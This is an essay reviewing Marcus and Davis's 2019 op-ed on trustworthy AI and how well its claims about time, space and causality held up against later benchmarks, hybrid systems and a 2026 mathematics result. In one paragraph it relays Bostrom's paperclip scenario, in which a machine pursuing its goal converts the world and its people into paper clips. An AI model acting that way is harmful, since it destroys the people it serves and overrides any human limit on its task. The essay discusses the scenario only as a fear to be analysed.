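# Marcus and Davis's 2019 op-ed "How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust" and how its forecast has fared

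## What did the op-ed argue, and what did it forecast?

*How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust* is a 2019 New York Times op-ed by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis. They argued that systems that only detect statistical patterns would not become sophisticated or trustworthy, and that researchers should build machines that start with a grasp of time, space and causality. The op-ed condenses the argument of their book *Rebooting AI*, published the same year. Davis dates the op-ed to 6 September 2019 in his list of *Writings for a general audience*.

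Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, studied how children learn language before turning to AI. He founded a machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in 2016, and in 2019 he was running a robotics startup, Robust.AI. Davis is a professor of computer science at the same university. He specializes in common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects, people, time and cause that adults share and rarely state. In their 2015 survey, *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, Davis and Marcus showed how much people know without having studied it, using questions such as whether a polyester shirt would do as a salad ingredient and whether sticking a pin into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot or in the pin.

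### AI in September 2019

Most of the AI that made news in 2019 relied on deep learning, which trains many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data so that they learn patterns instead of following hand-written rules. A network is made of simple connected units. Some represent the input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and others represent the possible outputs, such as the labels "cat" and "car", with further layers in between. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the strength of the connections until each input tends to produce the right output. The network that set off the boom in 2012 had 60 million adjustable values and learned from roughly a million photographs in about a thousand categories, according to Marcus's critique of the method, *Deep Learning* (2018).

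By 2019 deep learning had made speech transcription and photo tagging routine. The company DeepMind had also combined it with a search through possible moves to build AlphaZero, a program that played Go, chess and shogi at unprecedented levels.

Fluent computer-written text was a newer development. In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2, a large language model (a deep-learning system trained to predict text). GPT-2 had 1.5 billion adjustable values and was trained only to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could write coherently for a page or more, though it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI also tested it on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences in which working out what a pronoun refers to requires knowledge of the world. For example, if a council refuses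 demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, "they" means the council, but if "feared" is replaced with "advocated", it means the demonstrators. GPT-2 scored 70.7%, compared with a previous record of 63.7% and more than 92% for people. OpenAI's researchers expected such scores to rise with more data and computing power.

### The argument

Marcus and Davis write that people increasingly rely on AI that has not earned their trust, citing crashes of Tesla cars on Autopilot and two flawed Amazon programs. In their view, more of the same research would not help because the approach itself is flawed. They argue that researchers should stop building systems that merely get better at finding correlations and start building ones that "innately grasp" time, space and causality.

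Marcus and Davis illustrated each concept with an example or two. For time, they typed "Did George Washington own a computer?" into Google. Answering requires knowing when Washington lived and when the computer was invented, and placing both on a single timeline. None of the first ten results gave the answer. For space and causality, they used a cheese grater. A young child who has never seen one can work out why the holes have sharp edges and which part to hold, but no AI of the day could properly connect an object's shape with its use. They also imagined a photograph with two Derek Jeters in it. A network can learn to tell the baseball player from a Siamese cat, but it doesn't understand that there are many Siamese cats and only one Jeter, so it can't conclude that the picture must be fake. Nobody could trust a machine with gaps like these to work in a home as Rosie, the robot housekeeper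 in the cartoon *The Jetsons*, does.

Marcus and Davis's general premise is that all other thinking about the world depends on basic knowledge that everyone has without being explicitly taught. For example, everyone knows that an animal's life starts at birth and ends at death, and that two animals cannot ordinarily occupy the same space at once. Marcus and Davis complain that few people in AI were even trying to build in this knowledge. The closest they come to a forecast is their statement that doing so would be hard, "but we're not going to get sophisticated computer intelligence without it".

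Marcus and Davis then discuss a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a powerful machine, told to make paper clips, does not know when to stop and turns the whole world, people included, into paper clips. They think this fear comes largely from extrapolating from the mindless AI systems of their day. They argue that a machine that calculates only correlations has no concept of harm. If a machine knows about time, space and causality, they say, people can program it to follow a general instruction, such as the novelist Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics: a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm.

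Marcus and Davis conclude that society can either keep the current approach to AI and greatly restrict what the machines may do, or change the approach in the hope of building machines that people need not fear.

These examples are weak evidence about deep learning in general, because a search engine's poor links for an odd question reveal little about what a trained network could eventually learn. Marcus and Davis give their reasons for expecting the failures to last in earlier, longer work.

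### Three claims, and what would test them

The op-ed joins three claims that could turn out true or false separately.

The capability claim is that detecting statistical patterns will not yield a grasp of time, space and causality, or sophisticated intelligence. A system that learned from data alone and then reliably answered unfamiliar questions about when, where and why would count against the claim, while failures that persisted however much data and computing power developers added would support it. Because the claim depends on the word "grasp", a defender could always say that a machine gives the right answers without understanding them. But Marcus and Davis argued from things that machines could not do, so it is fair to test the claim by what machines can do.

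In his 2018 critique, Marcus had already proposed challenges that might push AI beyond learning from large labelled datasets. They included answering open-ended questions about an arbitrary video, building a tent or an IKEA shelf from instructions, and passing an eighth-grade science exam. In the month the op-ed appeared, Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019) reported in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* that their program Aristo had scored more than 90% on the exam's multiple-choice questions without diagrams. The best system of 2016 had scored 59.3%. Aristo combined eight solvers, some of them built for explicit reasoning, but those based on language models contributed most to the result. Clark and colleagues did not claim that Aristo answered questions as a person would, and its scores dropped by about ten percent when they added wrong answers chosen to fool it.

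The method claim is that the three concepts must be built into a system by design, not learned from data. This goes further than the capability claim because, even if today's pattern-learning were to fail, some other way of learning might succeed without any of these concepts built in. A system that acquired them through training would refute the method claim. Evidence that built-in concepts let systems do things that purely trained systems could not would support it.

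On safety, the op-ed claims that people could tell machines with these concepts not to do harm, and would then not need to fear them. The claim would be supported if harmful behaviour declined as understanding improved, but weakened if a machine demonstrably knew what harm was and caused it anyway.

Marcus and Davis gave no date and no probability for any of this. Without a deadline, one success can refute the capability claim, but until then the record can only make it more or less believable. They said deep learning works fine for certain tasks, such as tagging photographs, and they were not sceptical of machine intelligence as such. Marcus told The Economist, in *Don't trust AI until we build systems that earn trust*, that no physical law rules out machines with minds more powerful than the human one. He expected AI to have little effect on jobs in the next decade and a huge one in the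 next century.

### Where the ideas came from

Marcus based his view that pattern-learning has limits on a 1997 experiment, which he retells in the 2018 critique. He trained small neural networks on a very simple rule, which was to return whatever number they received. The numbers were in binary, with one unit for each digit, and the training set held only even numbers. The networks learned these and handled other even numbers, but failed on every odd one. Given 15, a network returned 14. Every even number ends in a binary 0, so the networks had never been trained to switch on the last unit. A person would have seen the rule at once. Marcus concluded that networks fill in the gaps between their examples but cannot go beyond the region those examples cover, and he thought the larger networks of 2018 still had this weakness.

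Marcus separately argued that deep learning has no inherent way to represent causality. A deep-learning system can easily learn that children's height and vocabulary rise together, but it has no inherent way to represent the reason, which is that children grow and learn words over the same years and neither causes the other. That takes a causal model, which represents what causes what and can be used to predict the effect of a change, for example that teaching a child new words will not make her taller.

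Davis came from a different tradition, which writes everyday knowledge down as explicit statements from which a program can draw conclusions. His 1990 textbook *Representations of Commonsense Knowledge* has separate chapters on time, space, physics and minds. By 2015 this approach had succeeded in some areas, and Davis and Marcus called reasoning about time "a largely solved problem". Given that Mozart was born before Beethoven and died younger, a program can infer that he died first, because the year of death is the year of birth plus the age at death, and both numbers are smaller for Mozart. Most such inferences require only a few simple inequalities.

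The hard part was translating ordinary language into the inequalities, and programs of the time could not even date the events in news stories very accurately. Large hand-built collections of knowledge had a worse record. The best known, CYC, began in 1984 as a ten-year project. Three decades later its public version held 239,000 concepts and about two million facts, and Davis and Marcus complained that an outsider could hardly tell what it had achieved. They therefore knew how poorly one version of their remedy had done, but in the op-ed they acknowledged the difficulty only by calling the task "a significant theoretical and practical challenge".

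The word "innately" comes from research on infants. The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke holds that children have "core knowledge" from early in life, including systems for understanding objects and their motions, understanding other agents and their goals, and finding their way. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, drew partly on her work to list ten things that AI might need from the start. The list included causality and representations of objects, locations and paths. He called the absence of time a "glaring omission". When he presented the list in a debate in October 2017, the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun replied that a machine needed none of the ten built in.

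Even if Spelke is right about babies, it does not follow that machines must start the same way. Marcus wrote that whether artificial intelligence requires similar machinery was "an open empirical question". In their Times op-ed twenty months later, he and Davis no longer treated the question as open.

### What the book adds

Marcus and Davis outlined the recipe in their book *Rebooting AI* in a November 2019 interview, InfoQ's *Q&A on the Book Rebooting AI*. A program would start with basic knowledge of time, space and causality, and probably of physical objects and people too. It would reason explicitly about how concepts relate, and draw on one general body of knowledge for all its tasks, whereas current systems learned each task in isolation. It would then keep learning from the world. This is a hybrid system that joins neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs, and relies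 heavily on learning. The philosophical critic Trujillo (2023), in *A Phenomenological Reply to Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis's Rebooting AI*, thought the recipe read more like a "wish list" than a path anyone could follow.

The book is more guarded about safety than the op-ed. In the excerpt that The Economist printed, Marcus and Davis say that common sense would make machines far more reliable but would not be enough. They also want good engineering practices, with wide safety margins, backup systems, and fail-safes for when everything else goes wrong, and extreme care with research on robots that design other robots. In the InfoQ interview they add human values and government regulation. In both places they treat understanding as one of several requirements, whereas the op-ed presents it as what would let people stop worrying.

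### The opposing view in 2019

Six months before the op-ed, the computer scientist Rich Sutton had argued the opposite in *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built in what they knew about the problem, which helped for a while. Then progress stalled, and the breakthrough came from search and learning, general methods that could use the growing amount of computation available. Sutton concluded that space and objects, concepts that Marcus and Davis would soon demand, belong to an endlessly complex world, and that designers should build in only the methods by which a machine can discover such things for itself.

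Sutton argues from history, but his examples are tasks with a clear measure of success, and common sense might not have followed the same pattern. He and Marcus also interpreted some of the same evidence in opposite ways. Marcus thought AlphaZero showed the value of built-in structure, since its programmers had supplied the rules of each game and the procedure for searching through moves. Sutton considered search one of the two general methods that work best in the long run. Both accepted that designers must build something in, but they disagreed about whether that should include knowledge of what the world contains.

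The machine-learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho raised a more practical objection in *a short note on "Rebooting AI" by Marcus & Davis*. He recommended the book to lay readers and liked its last part, on the real dangers of AI, but found it light as science. Machine-learning researchers had themselves discovered many of the failures it described and were working on them. Others were "a few manually selected examples" that Marcus and Davis had found by trying out products by hand. Where the book argued that general AI needs some particular ingredient, Cho found too many phrases like "seems to" and too little demonstration. He did not say that Marcus and Davis were wrong about common sense, but it was a conversation with the researcher Yejin Choi that had persuaded him of its importance, when she showed him her latest work on getting machines to learn it from natural language.

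## Did AI trained on data learn to reason about time, space and causes?

Answering the op-ed's question about George Washington's computer takes a small piece of reasoning about time that can also answer many other questions. Davis and Marcus later gave a language model a similar problem in the form of a photograph.

### Lifespans that overlap

Suppose someone posts a photograph said to show Pablo Picasso, Salvador Dalí, Andy Warhol, Gustav Klimt and Jackson Pollock together. People can share a photograph only if at some moment all of them were alive. That moment has to come after every birth and before every death, so it exists only if the latest birth came before the earliest death. With b for a year of birth and d for a year of death, the condition for n people is:

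max(b₁, …, bₙ) ≤ min(d₁, …, dₙ)

If the condition holds, these two years are also the earliest and latest possible dates for the photograph. In this group the latest birth is Warhol's, in 1928, and the earliest death is Klimt's, in 1918, so the condition fails and the photograph must be a fake or have the wrong names on it. The other three painters' dates make no difference.

In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) put this case to GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI released in 2020 as the successor to GPT-2. They supplied the two relevant dates, and GPT-3 concluded that the photograph was taken no earlier than 1928, which accounts for the births but not the deaths. GPT-3 gave an acceptable answer to a similar question about four composers, dating their photograph to Paris in 1918, between Poulenc's birth in 1899 and Satie's death in 1925. But it could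 have reached that answer by looking only at births, so the success is weak evidence that it could account for both births and deaths.

The Washington question has the same form. Nobody can own something invented after their death, and Washington died in 1799, about a century and a half before the first electronic computers. In 2019 Marcus and Davis also tried the question on Talk to Books, a Google service that answered with passages from a huge collection of texts. It returned 20 passages, some about Washington and others about the invention of computers, but none connected the two.

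Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, built a benchmark called StrategyQA from 2,780 yes-or-no questions that require this sort of unstated reasoning. To answer whether Aristotle used a laptop, a program has to infer that the dates matter, whereas asking whether he was alive when the laptop was invented makes the steps explicit. Other questions depend on different facts, such as the climate for whether penguins are common in Miami, or melting points for whether a microwave can melt a Toyota Prius battery. Geva and colleagues wanted only questions that a program could answer from Wikipedia, which excluded "Does Justin Bieber own a Zune?" Bieber and that music player existed at the same time, so dates can't settle the question, and someone would have to check his belongings.

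To stop the questions from following a pattern, the researchers gave each writer a single Wikipedia term and told them whether the answer had to be yes or no. They rejected a question if at least four of five existing models got it right, or if all three models that they kept retraining on the growing collection did. The researchers scored 87% on a sample of 100 questions, using Wikipedia. Always giving the more common answer scored 53.9%. A model built on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, scored 63.6%. It scored 70.7% when given the right Wikipedia paragraphs, and 72.0% when the question was also broken into the right steps.

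Even a model given the facts got more than a quarter of the questions wrong, so finding the facts was only part of the difficulty. The comparison with people is somewhat unfair, though, since the researchers had chosen the questions partly because other versions of RoBERTa got them wrong.

Researchers still used StrategyQA five years later. *ProEval* (2026) used it to test a method for estimating a model's error rate from a handful of questions. The test covered 16 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Questions that were hard for one model tended to be hard for the others. A shared weakness in reasoning might explain this, but obscure facts and ambiguous wording would have the same effect, and they were why people missed 13% of the questions in 2021.

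### What GPT-3 got wrong

Marcus and Davis had first tested GPT-3 in August 2020. OpenAI refused them access, so Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague who had it, ran the prompts for them. Most prompts began a short story about everyday life, which GPT-3 had to continue sensibly. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists 157 runs of about 80 different prompts, with 71 successes (45%), 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

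GPT-3 sometimes failed badly. Given a story in which you add a teaspoon of grape juice to your cranberry juice and drink it, it continued with "You are now dead." In another story, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 had the host cut the door in half with a table saw. Tipping the table on its side would often be enough.

Marcus and Davis rightly called their own totals "essentially meaningless". They had written the prompts to be difficult, tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded any that the game handled well. The failure rate on the remaining prompts therefore doesn't measure how often GPT-3 failed in general.

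In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander, who thought that AI was on a clear path to human-level intelligence, reran six of the failed prompts on that year's improved GPT-3. It got four right and one wrong, and the sixth answer was debatable. Davis and Marcus objected that someone who retests only the failures can find improvement but never deterioration. They then ran 80 of the prompts on the new version and counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The new version also failed some prompts that the 2020 version had passed. For example, the 2020 version correctly answered that if two of six frogs leave a log and three more join, seven are left, but the 2022 version answered five.

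The objection is sound, but a milder form of it applies to their own set of prompts. The set left out the prompts that AI Dungeon had handled in 2020, so nobody could tell whether the newer GPT-3 had become worse at those. The rise from 45% to 50% is also small enough to be due to chance.

Their grading was also strict. An answer succeeded only if it had no errors of content and no serious faults of style, so one mistake could fail a long answer. For example, GPT-3 wrote a sensible story in which a woman adopts a dog because a girl called Katie is allergic to it, but the story failed because its last line made Katie and the dog best friends. Davis and Marcus agreed that the 2022 version rambled less and made subtler errors, but their totals could hardly reflect that kind of progress.

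The individual answers are more informative than the totals about the op-ed's three concepts. GPT-3 got three of the five prompts about time right, a group that covered lifespans and clock times. It failed the Klimt photograph prompt and one in which a meeting starts at 3:30, runs for over an hour and still leaves someone able to catch a 4:30 train.

In a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-3 failed all four questions about what an astronaut on the Moon sees during an eclipse. In a solar eclipse, the Moon is between the Sun and the Earth, so the ground blocks the Sun from an astronaut on the near side. She sees a sunlit Earth with a dark spot where the Moon's shadow falls. In GPT-3's answer, she saw a black disk in place of the Sun. An astronaut on the far side never sees the Earth because the Moon is in the way, but in GPT-3's answer she watched the shadow cross it.

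In one story about cause and effect, Anna studies for days before an exam, while Lucy parties all week and glances at the textbook the night before. GPT-3 explained Lucy's higher score by saying that her study habits were more effective.

Four prompts about a restaurant that forgets to bring a soup spoon come closest to the cheese grater example. In three of them, GPT-3 suggested a fork. A fork's gaps let soup through much as a grater's holes let cheese through, so this is a failure to connect shape with use. But GPT-3 correctly wrote that a cookie used to stir lemonade fell apart. Neither result really tests the op-ed's example, in which a child works out the purpose of an object she has never seen, because forks and cookies appear constantly in the text that a language model learns from.

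Davis kept testing new systems, but the list in his *Reports on Informal Experiments*, which goes up to July 2025, includes no later test using these prompts. His later entries are mostly about mathematics and science problems, verse, and pictures of objects with unusual parts.

### The defeat of the Winograd schemas

Davis had better reason to trust the Winograd Schema Challenge, the pronoun test that OpenAI had tried on GPT-2. The computer scientist Hector Levesque had proposed it as a replacement for the Turing test, and Davis wrote most of the sentences, about three an hour. They come in pairs. In Levesque's best-known example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large in one version and too small in the other. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a simple rule such as picking the nearer noun will be right only half the time. To do better,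 it seemed, a program would have to know how objects fit into containers.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), by Kocijan, Davis, Marcus and colleagues, describes how programs came to do well on the test. At the only competition, in 2016, six programs tried a set of related pronoun problems, and the best scored 58%. Most of the others relied on hand-written knowledge that covered only the published examples, and did no better than chance on new ones. Large language models soon did much better. Kocijan and his colleagues reached 72.5% on the main collection in May 2019, and another team reached 90.1% in November, two months after the op-ed. People score around 95%. The successful systems had first learned from large amounts of ordinary text, and some had then trained further on sentences like those in the test.

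Kocijan and colleagues deny that this amounted to common sense. Some of the sentences could be solved by word association. When a tree crashes through a roof and someone has to get "it" repaired, a program can choose the roof because texts often mention roofs and repairs together. Other researchers found that such associations were enough for 37 of the 273 sentences. When another group made the scoring stricter and tried to remove both these clues and the effects of training on similar material, the scores of existing models dropped significantly.

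A deeper objection is that a model trained on pronoun questions may be able to use what it learned only on pronoun questions. People use the same knowledge for many purposes. Someone who understands why the trophy doesn't fit can also pack a box, follow a film in which somebody packs one, or write a program for a robot that loads containers. Kocijan and colleagues also note that models which chose the right noun often could not give the right explanation, or even pick it from a list.

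These are good reasons to doubt that a score of 90% meant what it would mean for a person. But the result still counts against the capability claim, because the test's designers expected that only a program with common sense could pass. Kocijan and colleagues admit that machine learning did well "in contrast to our expectations and predictions". They blame the assumption that a machine must solve a problem the way people do. They also grant that language models would quite likely succeed on new sentences about subjects the collection left out, and that the study with stricter scoring did not cover models that had learned from text alone, without training on the task.

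If the Winograd test was a bad measure, a better one is needed, and they suggest two. One would have a system read a long document and answer open questions about it in its own words. The other would have it carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Both are harder to grade than the Winograd test, which requires a choice between two nouns.

### From "cannot" to "not reliably"

In August 2020, Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 never inferred anything about the world from the words it was trained on. They softened this view in January 2025 in *AI still lacks "common" sense, 70 years later*, granting that newer models no longer make GPT-3's specific mistakes but maintaining that these models "still lack a robust understanding of the real external world".

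They cite new mistakes as evidence. In Davis's experiments, a model's answers implied that an astronaut on the far side of the Moon could see the Earth. It also confused a pendulum's upswing with its downswing, and two things moving apart with two things moving together. The essay calls the model "GPT-4o-preview", but they probably mean o1-preview, since Davis's own list includes an October 2024 study of it. o1-preview was OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. They say its successor, o1, could write and run a program to do geometrical calculations and still make very basic mistakes about where things are.

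The pendulum error involves causes as well as space, since gravity speeds the weight up on the way down and slows it on the way up. GPT-3 had made almost the same Moon error in June 2022, so the later model was no better on this point.

Davis and Marcus accept that developers can correct each mistake, but they write that new ones "keep rolling in because no robust solution has been found". This is a weaker complaint than the op-ed's. In 2019 they wrote that no existing AI could properly understand how an object's shape relates to its use, which a single counterexample would have disproved. In 2025 they were asking for reliability, which nobody can judge from a list of errors, because the list doesn't show whether the model failed one such question in three or one in a hundred. It also doesn't compare the model with people, who would get some questions about pendulums and eclipses wrong too.

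At the end of the 2025 essay, Davis and Marcus return to the idea behind the op-ed's picture of two Derek Jeters, calling for work on "entities that interact in space and persist in time". A model might reject that picture because it has learned the general idea or because the op-ed was in its training data, so well-known examples like this one are no longer good tests once a model has been trained on texts that discuss them.

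*CommonWhy* (2026), a newer benchmark, provides a partial check. It contains questions about causes that involve particular people, places and things, some famous and some obscure. Models write out their answers, which makes the benchmark closer to the kind of test that Kocijan and colleagues wanted. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 60.5% of the questions about well-known subjects and 57.1% of those about obscure ones.

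GPT-5.1 scored three points lower on the obscure subjects than on the famous ones. People have written far less about the obscure subjects, so its score should have fallen much further if it had mostly been repeating explanations from its training data. The gap suggests that it was doing something more general, but doesn't prove it, because an explanation of a famous volcano may also fit an obscure one, and a model could reuse it without working anything out.

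The scores are too low to call causal common sense a solved problem. Four answers in ten were wrong, though some of the errors may come from not knowing facts about an obscure subject rather than from bad reasoning. GPT-5.1 was also no longer OpenAI's newest model when the results appeared in May 2026, since *ProEval* had included GPT-5.2 a month earlier. The stronger models of late 2026 may well do better.

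Together, these tests count against the strict form of the capability claim. Systems that learned from data came to answer many questions about time, space and causes that Marcus and Davis had used to show what such systems lacked. The evidence that their answers were unreliable is good up to the beginning of 2025 and thinner after that. Whether data alone produced the improvement is a separate question.

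### Rosie

The op-ed used Rosie, the cartoon robot housekeeper, as its test of a machine's practical understanding of the world. A home robot has to act on what it infers about forks and doorways, not just answer questions about them, so a wrong inference can break a plate or hurt someone.

Davis and Marcus explain why housework is hard for machines even though computers simulate physics very well. Simulation works well when the task is to predict what will happen, the physical model is accurate, the shapes and positions of everything are known, and a precise prediction is useful. A kitchen seldom meets all of these conditions. A robot looking for scissors in a closed drawer can't simulate the contents because it doesn't know what they are. A person deciding whether a pan is too full to carry needs only a rough answer, and gets it without calculating the path of every drop. Davis and Marcus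 had published a system of explicit rules for reasoning about containers from incomplete information, but they concede that it was "hardly elegant" and covered only a small part of the problem.

The investor Marc Andreessen said that Sora, OpenAI's program for making videos from written descriptions, understood three-dimensional reality, so the fundamental challenge of robotics might be basically solved. Davis and Marcus replied that Sora still had trouble depicting someone blowing out a candle or tearing a sheet of paper in half. They also pointed out that its output is a stream of images that isn't divided into objects with properties, and saw little reason to think that a robot could use it to plan reliably.

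In January 2025 Marcus and Davis wrote that Rosie was still not doing anyone's housework. Tesla had recently shown off its humanoid robot, Optimus, but all or most of the common sense the robots displayed had apparently come from people operating them remotely. Those demonstrations are little help in judging what the best household robots could do unaided by December 2026, but they show that a robot's performance is poor evidence of its understanding unless the audience knows who is controlling it.

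## Did that progress come from the approach the op-ed rejected?

GPT-2, a leading text model when the op-ed appeared, was trained only to predict the next word. The leading models of 2026 begin the same way, but developers then train them further and connect them to other software. Whether the result is still the "pattern detection" that Marcus and Davis rejected depends on what each addition contributes.

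### From text prediction to tools

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a vast amount of text. The network assigns a probability to every piece that could come next, and training raises the probability of the one that did. Developers usually then train the model on examples of good answers, so that it responds to a request instead of continuing it. All of this is deep learning of the kind the op-ed criticized.

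The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a problem many times and a program marks each attempt, for example by comparing the answer with a known one or by running the model's code against tests. The algorithm then makes whatever led to the successful attempts more likely. The network is still learning from data, but the marking often follows explicit rules that people wrote. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can check the answers.

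This training also improves the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Each word a model writes becomes part of its input for the next one, so it can use its earlier steps much as a person uses scrap paper. This is also deep learning, because no one supplies rules for the reasoning.

The clearest use of symbols is in tools. The model writes a request in an agreed format, such as a short program. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model is reading. A calculator, a Python interpreter and a proof checker follow explicit rules, but the model has learned when to use them and what to give them.

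### What Marcus asked for in 2020

Five months after the op-ed, Marcus (2020) set out a four-part research programme in *The Next Decade in AI*. The first part was a hybrid system that would combine neural networks with operations on variables. A rule such as y = x + 2 works for every number, including numbers that were not in the system's training data, whereas his networks in the 1990s learned to copy even numbers but not odd ones.

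He also wanted a large store of knowledge, much of it abstract and causal, such as the knowledge that if a bottle of liquid breaks, some of the liquid will probably escape, whatever the bottle's size or color. The third part was reasoning, so that a system could work things out instead of memorizing every case.

The fourth was what he called cognitive models, which keep track of a particular situation as it changes. Suppose a child is alone at noon with a closed jar containing a cookie, and at 12:05 the jar is closed and the cookie is gone. A person can infer that the child opened the jar, took out the cookie and ate it, but can't tell whether the child closed the jar before or after eating. Marcus saw no reason to think that AI could make such inferences reliably without an internal model of events. He wrote that systems without such models would "forever resemble GPT-2", which had answered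 seventeen to the question about frogs on a log.

The op-ed's built-in concepts belong to the second part. Marcus argued for including them because a head start makes learning faster. He also made the much stronger claim that they were probably a prerequisite for any serious progress towards robust AI.

The modest version has some experimental support. In Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, the researcher Jiayuan Mao describes a system that uses a neural network to recognize objects and explicit rules to answer questions about them, such as whether one object is behind another. She says a purely neural system would need 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, while hers needs a tenth as many. The rules greatly reduce the data needed, but they are not indispensable if a purely neural system can reach the same accuracy with more examples.

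### Does using a tool count?

Marcus thinks events have proved him right. In July 2025 he argued in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that a language model calling a Python interpreter is a hybrid system. He pointed to xAI's Grok 4, which scored much better on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult benchmark, when it could use tools. Without tools, more computing power seemed to bring smaller and smaller gains.

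Marcus went further in April 2026, writing in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, was "the single biggest advance in AI since the LLM". Leaked source code had shown a 3,167-line component full of if-then rules, with 486 branch points, and he called this "massive vindication".

Marcus has a good case on hybrids. The deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton mocked the idea of combining deep learning with symbolic methods in 2018, and some prominent researchers still opposed it in late 2025. Sutton told Nature that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element was "probably a mistake", and LeCun has called such approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling, by contrast, said she would use anything that made her robots better, and developers of the leading models have in practice done much the same.

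But Marcus and Davis asked for something more specific than a hybrid. They wanted built-in concepts of time, space and causality, and a Python interpreter has none of these in the relevant sense. In the example of the photograph of painters whose lives may not have overlapped, a model can write a one-line Python program that correctly checks whether the latest birth came before the earliest death. But the rule that people must be alive to pose for a photograph isn't built into Python. The model has to supply that rule, which it learned from data.

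Marcus's wording blurs this difference. Writing about OpenAI's interpreter, he said developers were "innately building in that capacity, rather than learning it". The op-ed used "innately" to describe a grasp of time, space and causality, but here Marcus used it to describe the ability to run code. The rules in Claude Code are no closer to the op-ed's proposal, since Marcus describes them as pattern matching, not as knowledge of objects or events.

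He also says that only the first of his four parts has been realized and that the other three will follow. If so, today's models don't yet have the built-in concepts, so those concepts can't explain the improvement on common-sense questions since 2019. Marcus can fairly reply that these models are still too erratic to count as robust, which leaves open whether built-in concepts will be necessary for reliability.

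A 2026 robotics study from Tufts University, which Marcus discusses in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, is better evidence for his side. It used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of pieces in the right order. A hybrid with a symbolic planner succeeded on 95% of attempts with three blocks, against 34% for the best purely neural robot model. With four blocks, which the hybrid had not seen before, it succeeded on 78% of attempts, and the neural models never succeeded. A symbolic planner works from explicit statements of what each action requires and changes, which amount to a small causal model. However, this hybrid was built for one kind of task, as Marcus acknowledges, and it is much easier to write down the fixed rules of a puzzle than to describe everything a robot might deal with in a kitchen.

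### What networks learn inside

A network might also develop concepts that nobody built in. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for such concepts in Llama 2 models. They gave the models the names of places, historical figures and artworks, recorded the activity inside the network, and fitted a simple formula that used this activity to predict each place's coordinates or each person's or work's date. The formula also worked on names they had not used to fit it. Training to predict text had therefore produced something like a map and a timeline inside the models.

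This shows that the information is in the network, but not that the network reasons with it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) showed that a network can learn to predict how planets move without learning what causes the motion. They trained a network on the orbits of simulated planets until it predicted their paths well. When they adapted it to predict the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity.

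The two results are compatible because Gurnee and Tegmark tested for knowledge of locations and dates, while Vafa and colleagues tested for knowledge of a causal law. The orbit network was a small, specialized system, so its failure is only weak evidence about large models trained on physics textbooks and then on reasoning.

Marcus anticipated this kind of research in 2020. He wrote that if a successful network turned out to contain the machinery of symbol manipulation, this would be a victory for symbols as well as for neural networks, whatever its designers had intended. That is a reasonable point about symbols, but a network that developed the machinery in training would still count against the method claim, because nobody had to build it in.

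### The mathematics results

Mathematics is the hardest test of how much credit the learned part of a system deserves. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. This tightly limits how far the number of primes up to any given size can stray from its expected value.

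Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof against fixed logical rules. The proof uses Mathlib, a library of mathematics that people have written for Lean over many years. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Volunteers had confirmed that it proved exactly the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, and several independently written checkers had accepted it.

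Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but thought many people had misread it. AI had not done it alone, because an exceptionally talented mathematician had guided the work and Claude had relied on Lean, a symbolic system, and on Mathlib's two million lines. Other fields lack comparable tools, and their answers are much harder to check. He compared the result to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which astonished people but led to little outside chess.

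He is right about the guidance, but he understates what Claude did. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge credits the decisive idea to Claude. Mathematicians had used an older technique, Stepanov's method, to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting, using polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point. This has no obvious equivalent for the whole numbers, but Claude found a way to imitate it. Alpöge says he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument, so he can hardly have worked it out himself and left Claude to fill in the details.

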